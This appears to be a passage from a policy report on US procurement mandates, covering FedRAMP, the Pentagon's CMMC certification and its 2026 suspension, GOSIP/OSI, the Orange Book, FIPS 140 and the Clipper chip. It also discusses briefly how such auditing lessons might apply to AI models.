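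FedRAMP will accept no new applications for its old authorization route after June 11, 2027, and expects existing approvals under that route to end by 2029. Stricter rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities will take effect for every approved service on December 7, 2026, and any vendor that still doesn't follow them after March 7, 2027, will lose its approval. FedRAMP's schedules have often slipped, though. It planned to start a 20x pilot for high-impact services by September 2026, but in October it was still asking for comments on the requirements.

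### A bottleneck or a model for other programs

Industry groups had complained for years that FedRAMP was slow and focused on paperwork, and by 2025 the program's own managers agreed with much of this. They had also noticed that fixed requirements can lead vendors to offer less security than they otherwise would. If FedRAMP told vendors to run a check at least every 30 days, vendors promised to do it every 30 days, even where their commercial service did it daily. The paperwork was also unreliable. When GAO examined ten authorization packages at four agencies in 2019, all four agencies had incomplete plans for fixing known weaknesses, and three had gaps in their security plans and test reports.

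Tillipman defends FedRAMP's common baseline and shared assessment because most agencies lack the staff and equipment to test complicated technology themselves. Tillipman wants a similar structure for testing advanced AI models, with public standards and accredited outside assessors. Schoemaker also favors outside auditors, as long as the government makes the final decision, which is how FedRAMP works.

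The record suggests that FedRAMP was better designed than it was run. Having five agencies use each review is a real saving, and adding about 150 new services a year shows that the program can grow. The delays came mainly from the government, where sponsors were scarce and a small central office had to read every package. Outside assessors caused fewer problems, although some vendors told GAO that assessors interpreted the same requirement differently, which could add a lot to the cost.

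It is much harder to say whether FedRAMP made agencies more secure. Just under half of the 24 agencies in GAO's 2019 survey said it had improved the security of their data. FedRAMP's approval also covers only the vendor's side of security. In a later review, GAO found that the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration hadn't fully carried out key security practices for their own cloud systems.

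FedRAMP cleared its backlog in 2025 partly by moving nearly all its staff onto the job and partly by narrowing the final review. That review now checks that agencies have the information they need to judge the risk, and no longer tries to remove all of it. This may be the right division of labor, but it relies more on agencies that were often poor at reviewing packages. No published comparison seems to show whether the faster process catches as many weaknesses as the old one.

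## Cybersecurity certification for US defense contractors

FedRAMP required cloud vendors to hire an outside assessor from the start, but the Pentagon at first let its contractors vouch for their own security. It then spent six years preparing to require outside assessments, and suspended the plan in July 2026, four months before the main requirement was due to take effect.

The rules protect information rather than products. Contractors hold a great deal of controlled unclassified information, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. This information isn't secret, but a law or policy requires agencies to safeguard it. A spy who can't get into the Pentagon's network can look for the same drawings on a supplier's network.

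The Pentagon has more leverage than the buyers in the earlier cases because it is the main customer for missiles and warships, so their makers can't easily stop selling to it. But the rules also apply to small firms far down the supply chain, and a machine shop that cuts a few brackets for a missile maker may earn most of its money elsewhere.

### Contractors certify themselves

A contract clause called DFARS 252.204-7012 requires Pentagon contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the standards agency that maintains the FedRAMP controls. Among other things, contractors must ask users for a second proof of identity at login, limit what each user can reach, and install security patches. They must also report break-ins and impose the clause on subcontractors that handle protected information.

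According to Schoemaker, the cybersecurity requirement began in 2016 and became mandatory in 2017. Contractors certified their own compliance, and the Pentagon didn't check a firm's network before giving it a contract.

In 2019 auditors examined nine contractors and found they weren't meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. The Pentagon responded by setting three levels of confidence in a contractor: low if the contractor had assessed itself, medium if officials had read its security plan and interviewed staff, and high if they had inspected its systems on site.

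The results remained poor. A 2022 Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers listed hundreds of unmet requirements, but that could be as few as two or three per firm, so it doesn't show that most were badly insecure. A survey of 300 defense suppliers the same year is more worrying. Seventy percent said they complied, based on their own assessments, but only 13 percent met the minimum.

Some of this was the government's fault. The 2019 audit also found that officials had sent out documents without the markings that tell a contractor how to handle them. The Pentagon didn't require its own staff to train on the subject until 2020, three years after the rule became mandatory for suppliers.

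Self-certification also puts IT staff in an awkward position, because reporting a fault to their bosses may look like reporting their own failure, according to the Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the Pentagon's outside assessors. The Cyber AB had to meet the same 110 requirements and admits that its own self-assessments weren't rigorous enough. It wouldn't exist without outside assessment, so it has an interest in arguing against self-certification, but the 2022 survey supports its argument.

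### The certification scheme and its levels

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020. The first version would have required most suppliers, 221,286 firms, to get an outside assessment before they could win a contract.

Suppliers and some agencies objected to the paperwork. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued in an op-ed that the scheme gave private assessors the government's job of deciding who is fit to bid on a contract. The Pentagon also received about 850 public comments. It went back to the three confidence levels while it revised the scheme, and the new version cut the number of firms needing an outside assessment by about 65 percent, to 78,085.

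The revised scheme became a regulation in October 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). It has three levels, and a contract specifies which one a bidder needs.

| Level | Information the firm holds | Requirements | Who checks | Since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm, every year | In force |
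| 2 (self) | Less sensitive controlled information | 110 | The firm, every three years | In force |
| 2 (certified) | Most controlled information | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | The most sensitive controlled information | 110, plus 24 more | Government inspectors | Suspended |

At every level, someone at the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Level 1 firms must meet all 15 requirements from the start. According to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), a Level 2 firm can win a contract with a few gaps if it closes them within 180 days.

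The levels apply to subcontractors too. If a missile maker sends a machine shop a controlled drawing, the shop needs its own Level 2 status before it can take the work. A firm that never deals with the Pentagon can therefore lose business by failing an assessment.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme in four phases. The first, mainly self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments were to follow on November 10, 2026, and Level 3 inspections a year later. By November 2028 the scheme would have applied to every covered contract, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

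### What it costs to comply

Schoemaker reports that the Pentagon, in its draft rule, estimated that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment about $37,000. Across some 80,000 companies, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year. The Pentagon estimated the scheme's total cost to contractors at about $4 billion a year.

These figures exclude the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors had been required to meet them since 2017. For a firm that had never done so, that cost could easily exceed the costs counted here. The Cyber AB, itself a small organization, paid an outside company to run much of its security, bought a practice assessment and moved its sensitive data to a version of Microsoft's cloud built for government work, which it calls "extremely expensive." Defense suppliers are thus among the customers who pay for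 the separate government clouds that FedRAMP encouraged.

The Pentagon expected to eventually bear much of this cost. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) quoted an official warning program managers that contractors would include it in their rates. That helps a large firm with years of contracts ahead of it, but does little for a startup that has to spend the money before it wins a contract.

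A contractor can also limit the cost by isolating the protected information and securing only that part of its network, as the Cyber AB did. The firm's other customers then gain little, because their data stays outside the secured part. The Cyber AB reports that companies and individuals from 30 countries have joined the scheme, but the scheme still covers only the military supply chain. There is no good evidence of spillover to ordinary commercial buyers.

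### Too few assessors for the deadline

In late 2025 the scheme had 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS. GAO had warned, CSIS added, that the Pentagon hadn't shown whether they could meet demand. By mid-August 2026 the Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors. They had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025, roughly 2.6 percent of those that would eventually need certification.

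Certifying 78,000 contractors every three years means about 26,000 assessments a year. If each takes a team of three, 1,100 assessors make about 370 teams, and each team would need to finish more than one assessment a week. That pace isn't realistic because each assessment covers 110 requirements. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that experts thought the scheme needed thousands of assessors.

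But the shortage of assessors at the first deadline was probably temporary. The Pentagon didn't need all 78,000 certificates in November 2026, since it would have added the requirement to contracts gradually over two years. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, which is plausible. The number of assessors grew by about three-quarters in less than a year. If it had kept growing by three-quarters a year, there would have been roughly 4,000 by then, and each team would have had about 20 assessments a year.

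### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the War Department (2026) suspended the second phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole scheme. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that compliance cost small businesses too much and that there weren't enough assessors to meet the November deadline. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

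Under a second memo, contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). They had to amend solicitations as soon as practicable and contracts by the next option or routine modification (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026). The original clause and the self-assessments stayed in force, and the Pentagon said it would carry out some inspections itself.

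The timing of the suspension surprised the industry, though Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) noted that the complaints about cost were years old.

Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments and that over half favored the pause, according to Harper's (2026) *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Many of the responses didn't come from contractors, which makes this weaker support than it sounds. Internal summaries obtained by Federal News Network covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry, according to *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, a security company that sells CMMC services.

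The same summaries cast doubt on the main argument for the pause. Some respondents complained about the price of an outside assessment, but they also frequently mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and confusion over which information they had to protect. Most of those costs come from the 110 requirements, which the pause left in place, so small firms that obey the rules still have to pay them. The pause saves the most money for contractors that weren't complying, because they can keep avoiding those costs without facing an assessor.

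In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported the task force's short- and medium-term options. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had not yet approved any of them or set a new date.

Most contractors don't seem to have given up on certification. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which carries out the assessments, had a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one. Redspin's customers are more likely than other firms to want a certificate, so the true share is probably lower. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two other industry surveys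 found contractors increasingly confident that they complied but less able to prove it.

The assessors lost more. Hundreds of companies and thousands of people had paid for training and accreditation because the Pentagon had promised them work. The Pentagon gave professionals a reason to train, as California's green-building cities did, but then withdrew its commitment. The next agency that asks people to train for a future mandate may find them harder to persuade. The Cyber AB warned that its assessors, who had already waited three years for the last rules, probably couldn't survive another long wait for new ones.

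### How a false certification becomes fraud

While outside assessments are suspended, a contractor that lies about its security mainly risks liability under the False Claims Act. The act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim.

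The case against a defense contractor goes roughly like this:

1. The contract requires the 110 security measures, and the contractor records a score or signs a statement saying how far it meets them.
2. The contractor sends invoices, each of which is a claim for payment.
3. If the contractor knew that the statement was false, and the truth would have affected the government's decision to pay, the invoices are false claims.

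Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* concludes that it doesn't matter if a contractor's parts worked and no hacker got in. It bases this on two 2025 settlements, MORSE Corp's for $4.6 million and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation's for $875,000.

MORSE, a Massachusetts defense firm, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year, a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. MORSE didn't correct the score until 2023, after receiving a subpoena. In its case against Georgia Tech, the Justice Department said the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, settled an earlier case for $9 million in 2022.

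Insiders started all three cases. The act allows private people to sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers. Aerojet's former head of cybersecurity received $2.61 million. Rewards this large give current and former IT employees a reason to report missing controls, so the act can deter executives from signing false statements even where no one inspects.

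The deterrent depends on the size of the settlement and the odds of getting caught. Suppose a firm could save $300,000 by skipping some controls and lying about it. If getting caught costs $4.6 million, as it cost MORSE, a 7 percent chance of getting caught is enough to make lying unprofitable on average. If it costs $875,000, the chance has to be about one in three. Legal fees and lost reputation would lower both thresholds. At a small firm whose only IT worker is a relative of the owner, and so unlikely to report the lie, the chance may be close to zero.

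The Cyber AB argues that the Pentagon has already tried relying on the False Claims Act, and that contractors misreported their security for years while it was in force. The argument is strong, but most of the evidence comes from before or just after October 2021, when the Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud by contractors. No later study shows whether settlements from that campaign have made self-assessments more accurate.

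The act also has gaps that more settlements wouldn't close. It punishes lying, so a firm that honestly reports terrible security hasn't broken it. The Supreme Court also held in 2016 that if the government keeps paying a firm despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence the requirement didn't matter to the decision to pay. Agencies that ignore their own rules, as many did with Energy Star and FedRAMP, therefore make fraud harder to prove.

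Still, lawyers see enough risk to warn clients not to relax. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the pause may increase contractors' risk, because investigators will scrutinize firms' claims about themselves more closely when no assessor has confirmed them.

### The software attestation that lasted nineteen months

Self-certification requirements that rest on an executive order can also end quickly. In May 2021, after Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update, President Biden ordered the government to buy only software that vendors had developed securely.

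The White House budget office turned this into a purchasing mandate in September 2022 with memo M-22-18. Each vendor's chief executive or a delegate had to sign a form stating that the vendor followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting the systems it builds software on and checking components from other sources. Nobody had to check the form. Vendors objected to early drafts, the budget office moved the deadlines, and the government didn't publish the final form until March 2024. Agencies began collecting forms for critical software that June and for other software in September.

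In January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the government's cybersecurity agency to start checking the forms. President Trump cancelled that part of the order in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the mandate in another memo, M-26-05, calling the process burdensome and leaving each agency to decide what assurance it wanted from vendors. Agencies may still use the form.

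The government took three years to go from the order to the first forms, then dropped the requirement nineteen months later. A vendor that delayed complying would have avoided most of the work. Congress had never written the form into law, and the budget office hadn't made it part of the federal purchasing regulations, so a new administration could remove it without public comment.

CMMC had a firmer legal basis, but the Pentagon still stopped its most important part in a day by telling contracting officers not to use the provisions that called for outside assessments. It did this without repealing the regulation, which would have required notice and comment. A formal regulation protected the 2016 clause better because contractors had already agreed to it in thousands of contracts and the Pentagon wanted to keep it.

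### A 2024 forecast for AI

In a 2024 paper, Schoemaker drew five lessons from this history about using purchasing rules to manage the risks of AI, and two years later most of them look right.

The paper advised the government to match its requirements to the risk and to audit only the riskiest systems. The Pentagon had already cut the number of outside assessments by 65 percent, but the remaining 78,000 were still more than it could manage on schedule. The requirements are also blunt, since a Level 2 firm has to meet all 110 whatever it makes. When the Pentagon asked which ones reduced risk the most, the Cyber AB picked multifactor authentication and said that much of the documentation added cost without improving security.

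Schoemaker's warning about training government staff has held up best. The 2019 audit found that officials weren't marking sensitive documents properly. Without those markings, contractors can't tell which files to protect. In 2026, after years of training, contractors and officials still called poor marking a main problem, according to a post from Davies's office that Harper quotes.

The record on outside auditors is more mixed. Schoemaker insisted that the government keep the final decision, partly because of Kendall's objection. But in 2026 the Pentagon complained about the cost and the number of assessors, not about who made the decision. Schoemaker also expected audits to work better for AI, because an auditor would examine one product instead of a whole company. The comparison with FedRAMP supports this, because its assessors had to cover several hundred cloud services rather than 78,000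 contractors.

The fifth lesson was that contracts should require suppliers to report incidents. The Pentagon's clause still requires this, but no published figures show how many break-ins contractors report or how many they do not.

Schoemaker's list didn't include the possibility that the government would change its mind. The paper treated industry's objections as a reason to design audits carefully. The Pentagon had narrowed its scheme in response to those objections before the first phase began. Contractors also complained about the narrower version, and the suspension came when only about 2,000 of them had paid for a certificate.

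## Three mandates that did not spread: OSI networking, Orange Book ratings and the Clipper chip

The Pentagon suspended outside security assessments of its contractors in July 2026, citing the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. In the early 1990s, by contrast, federal agencies themselves weakened a purchasing mandate for computer networks. From August 1990, an agency buying network products had to specify OSI (Open Systems Interconnection), a family of protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. The government dropped the requirement in May 1995, after many agencies had invested heavily in TCP/IP, the rival family that the internet uses.

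### Why the government chose OSI

In the 1970s, computers from different makers usually couldn't exchange data. According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), the British computer industry proposed common standards in 1977, partly to reduce the power of IBM and the national telephone monopolies. The International Organization for Standardization took on the work, and General Motors, Digital Equipment and many governments backed it.

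Researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed TCP/IP, but in 1985 the National Research Council advised even that department to move gradually to OSI. OSI also looked like the natural choice for businesses, because the internet's managers kept commercial traffic off its subsidized backbone until 1992. The Commerce Department was therefore following wide agreement when it adopted the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) in 1988.

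One explicit objective of NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) was to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products, extending the mandate's effect beyond government. According to *GOSIP Overview*, vendors had to conform to the profile to compete for part of $22.5 billion in government procurement. The government's share of the network market is unclear.

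### What agencies had to buy

The first version of GOSIP covered email and file transfer, and from October 1992 agencies also had to specify OSI for remote terminal access. NIST planned public registers where a buyer could check a supplier's conformance claim and see which products had worked together.

An agency head could waive the rule if following it would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government didn't offset. The agency had to put each waiver decision in writing, send copies to NIST, notify two congressional committees, and publish a notice where bidders would see it. The announcement of the standard set no penalty for agencies that ignored the rule.

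Agencies had an easier way to avoid using OSI than getting a waiver. NIST let them buy other network products in addition to OSI ones "for the indefinite future," so an agency could pay for the OSI software and run its network on something else.

### Software that stayed in its box

OSI's products arrived late because its committees worked slowly. Any interested party could join the design process, and each standard had to pass four formal stages. Russell describes a long dispute between telephone engineers, who wanted to set up a path before sending data, and computer scientists, who wanted to send each packet separately. The committees settled it by including both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and got a standing ovation.

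TCP/IP already worked. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had helped pay programmers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. On January 1, 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP or lose their connection. That was also a mandate, but it governed what contractors used, so they could not comply by buying a product and leaving it unused.

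In October 1993, NIST acknowledged in *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility* that buyers could find fewer OSI products than internet products. In a naval master's thesis, Laxen (1993) pointed to the same shortage and to the many older systems already in service.

Several accounts describe agencies buying OSI products to comply with the mandate without using them. Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, quotes a history in which network administrators kept running TCP/IP because the mandate covered only purchases. Carpenter (2013), in *OSI*, recalled hearing from someone at a federal research network that they had to order and pay for the software but "didn't have to open the box." Tech Monitor reported unnamed observers making a similar claim about most OSI technology that agencies had bought under the rule. These accounts are secondhand, and nobody seems to have measured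 how much of the technology went unused. They are consistent with the continued growth of TCP/IP despite the mandate, which Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, identified as the trend that prompted the government's review.

Vendors also put resources into OSI because the government had chosen it. Carpenter's message quotes Bill Nowicki, who said he was the only person working on TCP/IP at Sun Microsystems in the 1980s, while the marketing department wanted 20 times as many people on OSI. Nowicki once answered a support call from the Corporation for Open Systems, a group that promoted OSI, and found that it used TCP/IP for its own work.

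### The retreat of 1995

In September 1993, at the White House budget office's request, NIST appointed nine federal officials to review the policy. Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, says in *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) that he thinks he asked for the review as president of the Internet Society, but that he may be misremembering.

The panel's draft drew 81 comments, which Milo Medin, a panel member from NASA, summarized in NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*. American organizations favored the draft by two to one, while comments from abroad ran three to one against it and most standards bodies objected strongly. Medin was hardly neutral, since he wrote in the same slides that "reason has (more or less) prevailed."

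The panel concluded in 1994 that no single family of protocols met all of the government's needs, and it wanted agencies to choose according to cost, their existing systems and what vendors were selling. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement and listed internet standards among those agencies could use. Congress then told agencies in general to use standards developed by industry bodies, as NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016) explains.

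OSI failed mainly because it lacked finished products that worked better than what agencies already had. Britain also announced its BIM mandate before the standards for it existed, but it published them before the rule took effect, and no established rival was doing the same job.

The main rival explanation is that the government funded OSI's competitor, TCP/IP. Russell argues that decades of subsidy gave TCP/IP a commercial advantage, and Internet Hall of Fame (2015) credits steady support from two federal research agencies. The subsidy surely helped, but OSI was also losing to networks that the government hadn't subsidized. Louis Pouzin, a French networking pioneer, wrote in 1991 that companies found it easier and quicker to use one maker's proprietary system, or TCP products, than to wait for OSI.

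### Security grades for operating systems

The Defense Department's Orange Book, by contrast, applied to operating systems that vendors were already selling. The military wanted to keep secrets on computers that people without security clearances could also use. The Air Force's airlift command needed this by 1970, but a Pentagon task force had concluded that commercial software couldn't provide it. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Pentagon first paid contractors to build secure systems, then decided in the late 1970s to write criteria and test commercial products against them. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later worked for a vendor, Microsoft.

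The criteria came out in August 1983 and graded systems from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At C2, users could decide who opened their files, and the system logged what each person did. From B1 up, the system itself labeled information by classification and stopped programs from copying secrets to places where uncleared people could read them. An A1 system also needed a formally verified design.

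The Pentagon expected vendors to get C2 ratings for their existing products and then earn higher ones. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the grades they considered important.

### How an evaluation worked

To get an Orange Book rating, a vendor submitted its product to a center at the National Security Agency. A team of government employees and staff from federally funded research centers studied the product's design and tests, then decided whether it met the requirements for the rating. Products that passed went on a public list. The government evaluated the products itself, whereas FedRAMP later relied on private assessors.

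The criteria left much to the evaluators' judgment. An early draft named real systems as examples of each grade, but the final version omitted them, and most of the evaluators had not written the criteria. The draft listed IBM's security add-on as an example of C2, but the add-on got only a C1 in 1984 because it didn't guarantee that new files would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that guaranteeing this would slow the machine too much. A competitor's product did guarantee it and got a C2.

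Vendors and evaluators argued about such questions on an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." By the mid-1980s evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 products, although the criteria required little design documentation at that grade. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers didn't use.

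The rating process, which Lipner calls time-consuming and costly, often lagged behind the products, so buyers who insisted on a rated version had to accept an old one. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994, but it didn't get its C2 rating until July 1995, two months after version 3.51 went on sale. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and got its rating in late 1999, shortly before Microsoft replaced it with Windows 2000.

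### C2 by '92

Few vendors moved up to the higher Orange Book grades. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had earned a B2 rating or higher. Digital Equipment canceled its attempt at a high grade that year because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

The government had already lowered its goal. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92." Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of the same product, show when vendors responded.

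| Years | Evaluations completed | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984–1987 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1988–1992 | 20 | 4 |
| 1993–1995 | 33 | 11 |
| 1996–1998 | 13 | 4.3 |

Most of the surge came in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline. Of the 76 evaluations, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above.

The policy more or less worked at the C2 level. Vendors usually submitted the operating system they sold to everyone, so an agency would have had trouble buying a commercial one that hadn't been through a C2 evaluation. Private customers got the same features, which are now ordinary, but Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them without the program. Many of the firms that earned ratings later disappeared.

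Private customers had no use for the label-based controls required at Orange Book ratings of B1 and above, and government customers had little use for them. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, a system built on the underlying security model proved almost unusable. Lipner concludes that the government wasn't a large enough customer to change how vendors built their products.

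### The Common Criteria

European countries set up their own evaluation schemes, partly because the American program accepted only US vendors. Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. Governments agreed in the late 1990s to replace the separate schemes with the Common Criteria, an international standard. By 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine others accepted the results.

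Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a document listing its product's security features, often following a template that a group of buyers has agreed on. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. The method shares some of the Orange Book's problems. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding security holes in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than the others. In 2014, the American program stopped evaluating whole operating systems because the benefit didn't justify the cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

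Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance*, surveyed more than 250 people in late 2021, mostly from organizations operating in Australia. About 60 respondents answered the questions about what holds back adoption:

- 61 percent agreed that evaluation takes too long compared with the life of a product.
- 54 percent thought it cost too much for the benefit.
- 46 percent complained that countries didn't fully recognize one another's certificates.
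- 37 percent strongly agreed that certification didn't seem to drive commercial customers' purchases.

The researchers recruited many respondents through Common Criteria conferences, user groups and lists of certified vendors. Those people know the process well, but vendors have a reason to complain about a test they must pay for. Still, 61 percent rejected the idea that certification adds nothing to a product, so the respondents didn't simply dislike the scheme.

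Sun and colleagues cite estimates that certification takes six months to a year and costs about $250,000 over its lifetime. One respondent said that a certified release is "years old by the time certification is obtained." Another, from a telecommunications equipment company, pointed out that cloud products may change every month. The largest group of certified products was chips, smart cards and related devices, with 580 in December 2021. A smart card chip can stay the same for years, which probably makes slow evaluation less of a problem.

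### Encryption modules, a slow test that vendors accept

Vendors put up with slow reviews when federal buyers insist on certification. FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules (the parts of a product that do its encryption), is the best example. NIST issued it in 1994 and began a validation program with the Canadian government the next year. The vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module, and the two governments review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

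Agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive unclassified data, and since 2002 agency heads have been unable to waive the rule. FedRAMP and the Pentagon's 110 security requirements for contractors both include it. A vendor whose encryption lacks a certificate can therefore lose sales in several federal programs at once.

NIST reported that the tests also found security flaws in nearly half of the early modules, and vendors could fix them before getting a certificate.

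By 2024 a vendor could wait well over a year in NIST's review queue after the laboratory had finished, and NIST began granting interim certificates to shorten the wait. Vendors were also moving to a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, because NIST planned to move remaining certificates under the old version to a historical list on September 21, 2026.

Vendors can tolerate this partly because a module is small. A company can put one validated module into many products and keep updating everything around it, though a fix to the module itself may need a new review. Adding the module to the ordinary commercial version also costs little, so private customers often have it without knowing, but few use it as the government does. Windows has a setting that restricts programs to validated encryption, but in 2014 Microsoft stopped recommending it to customers with no legal need for it.

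The Orange Book's higher grades failed mainly because too few customers wanted what those grades required. Slow evaluation is the strongest rival explanation, and it did make ratings less useful. But vendors accepted slow reviews for C2, as they do for FIPS 140, because federal buyers demanded the result. At B2 and above, hardly any buyers did, even among the agencies the Pentagon had in mind. IBM had already built its B2 system when it gave it away, so a faster review would not have saved it.

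### A telephone chip with government keys

The Clinton administration's attempt to spread a particular kind of telephone encryption depended even more on customers, because private buyers were free to refuse it. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into a telephone and scrambled calls. Law enforcement officials feared that criminals would use such devices to defeat wiretaps. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced an alternative, a microchip called Clipper that the National Security Agency had designed.

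Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury Department. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both halves and decode the calls. This is called key escrow. AT&T agreed to use the chip in its device.

The administration planned to create a market for Clipper through federal orders instead of asking Congress to make the chip compulsory. It hoped that large early sales would lower the price and lead other companies to adopt it. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's devices. In February 1994 the government made the technology a federal standard. Agencies didn't have to use it, so Clipper was weaker than a purchasing mandate, and no agency or vendor faced a penalty for choosing something else.

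The government had more leverage over exports. US law then treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a license to sell it abroad. The administration offered easier export approval for Clipper devices, which gave American manufacturers a reason to use the chip even if they expected few federal sales.

### Who refused to buy it

Private customers didn't follow the government's lead. The Justice Department was the only large buyer, and AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, a high price for a product that left a copy of the customer's key with the government. NIST received more than 300 comments on the proposed standard, nearly all of them hostile. In a March 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it did.

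Computer companies also objected, because foreign customers had reason to avoid a product whose keys were held by two US agencies. Companies outside the United States already sold hundreds of encryption products and could advertise that the US government held no keys to them. Anyone with a computer could get free encryption software. An American firm risked losing customers abroad if it adopted Clipper, while refusing meant losing at most some federal orders and easier export approval.

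Vice President Al Gore signaled in a July 1994 letter to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would consider other approaches for computer networks. Later proposals would have let private organizations hold the keys, but these did not persuade the industry either. The government relaxed most of its export limits in 2000, and NIST withdrew the Clipper standard in 2015.

Foreign competition is a strong rival explanation for the failure, since it gave manufacturers a commercial reason to refuse. But it mattered because customers disliked the government's keys. If customers hadn't cared, foreign firms would have gained nothing by selling devices without them. The price is a harder objection to answer, because few people in the mid-1990s would have paid more than $1,000 to scramble their calls, whoever held the keys. Price alone could explain the low sales, but not the hostile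 comments or the poll.

Clipper's main weakness was that it didn't benefit the person paying for it. Energy Star's sleep feature could cut the owner's electricity bill, and a C2-rated system gave its owner a log of who had used it. Clipper's key escrow helped the police, but the customer paid for it. The government ordered only about 9,000 devices, too few to make up for this.

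## Which conditions made vendors comply across the industry

The table covers the seven purchasing mandates described so far and, in the eighth row, the Clipper chip. The chip wasn't a mandate, because agencies could ignore it, but the government hoped that government orders for it would change the private market in the same way.

| Case | Government's share of the market | Who checked | Penalty for failing | Cost to vendors | Separate government version | What happened outside government |
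| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy Star computers | 10% at most | Vendors, until 2011 | None for agencies | Almost nothing per unit | Possible, but dearer than one version | Most computers got the label |
| Section 508 | Small | Vendors, with some agency testing | Complaints against the agency | Low for software features, high for captions | Seldom worth it for software | Vendors' reports spread; effect on products unclear |
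| BIM | Below the 30–40% that the whole public sector buys | Government clients | None named for departments | High to learn, lower after that | A nuisance for firms that had learned BIM | About 70% of survey respondents use it |
| FedRAMP | Small | Outside assessors, then agencies | Removal from the marketplace | $0.3m–$3.7m reported | Yes, and nearly all vendors made one | State governments copied it; private customers gained little |
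| CMMC | Very large for weapons, small for some suppliers | Contractors; outside assessors for about 2,000 firms | Lost contracts, fraud suits | About $37,000 a year for an outside assessment, plus the security itself | Yes, by walling off part of the network | No good evidence of change |
| OSI networking | Unclear | Planned public registers | None | Unknown, probably high | Yes, sold beside TCP/IP | TCP/IP won |
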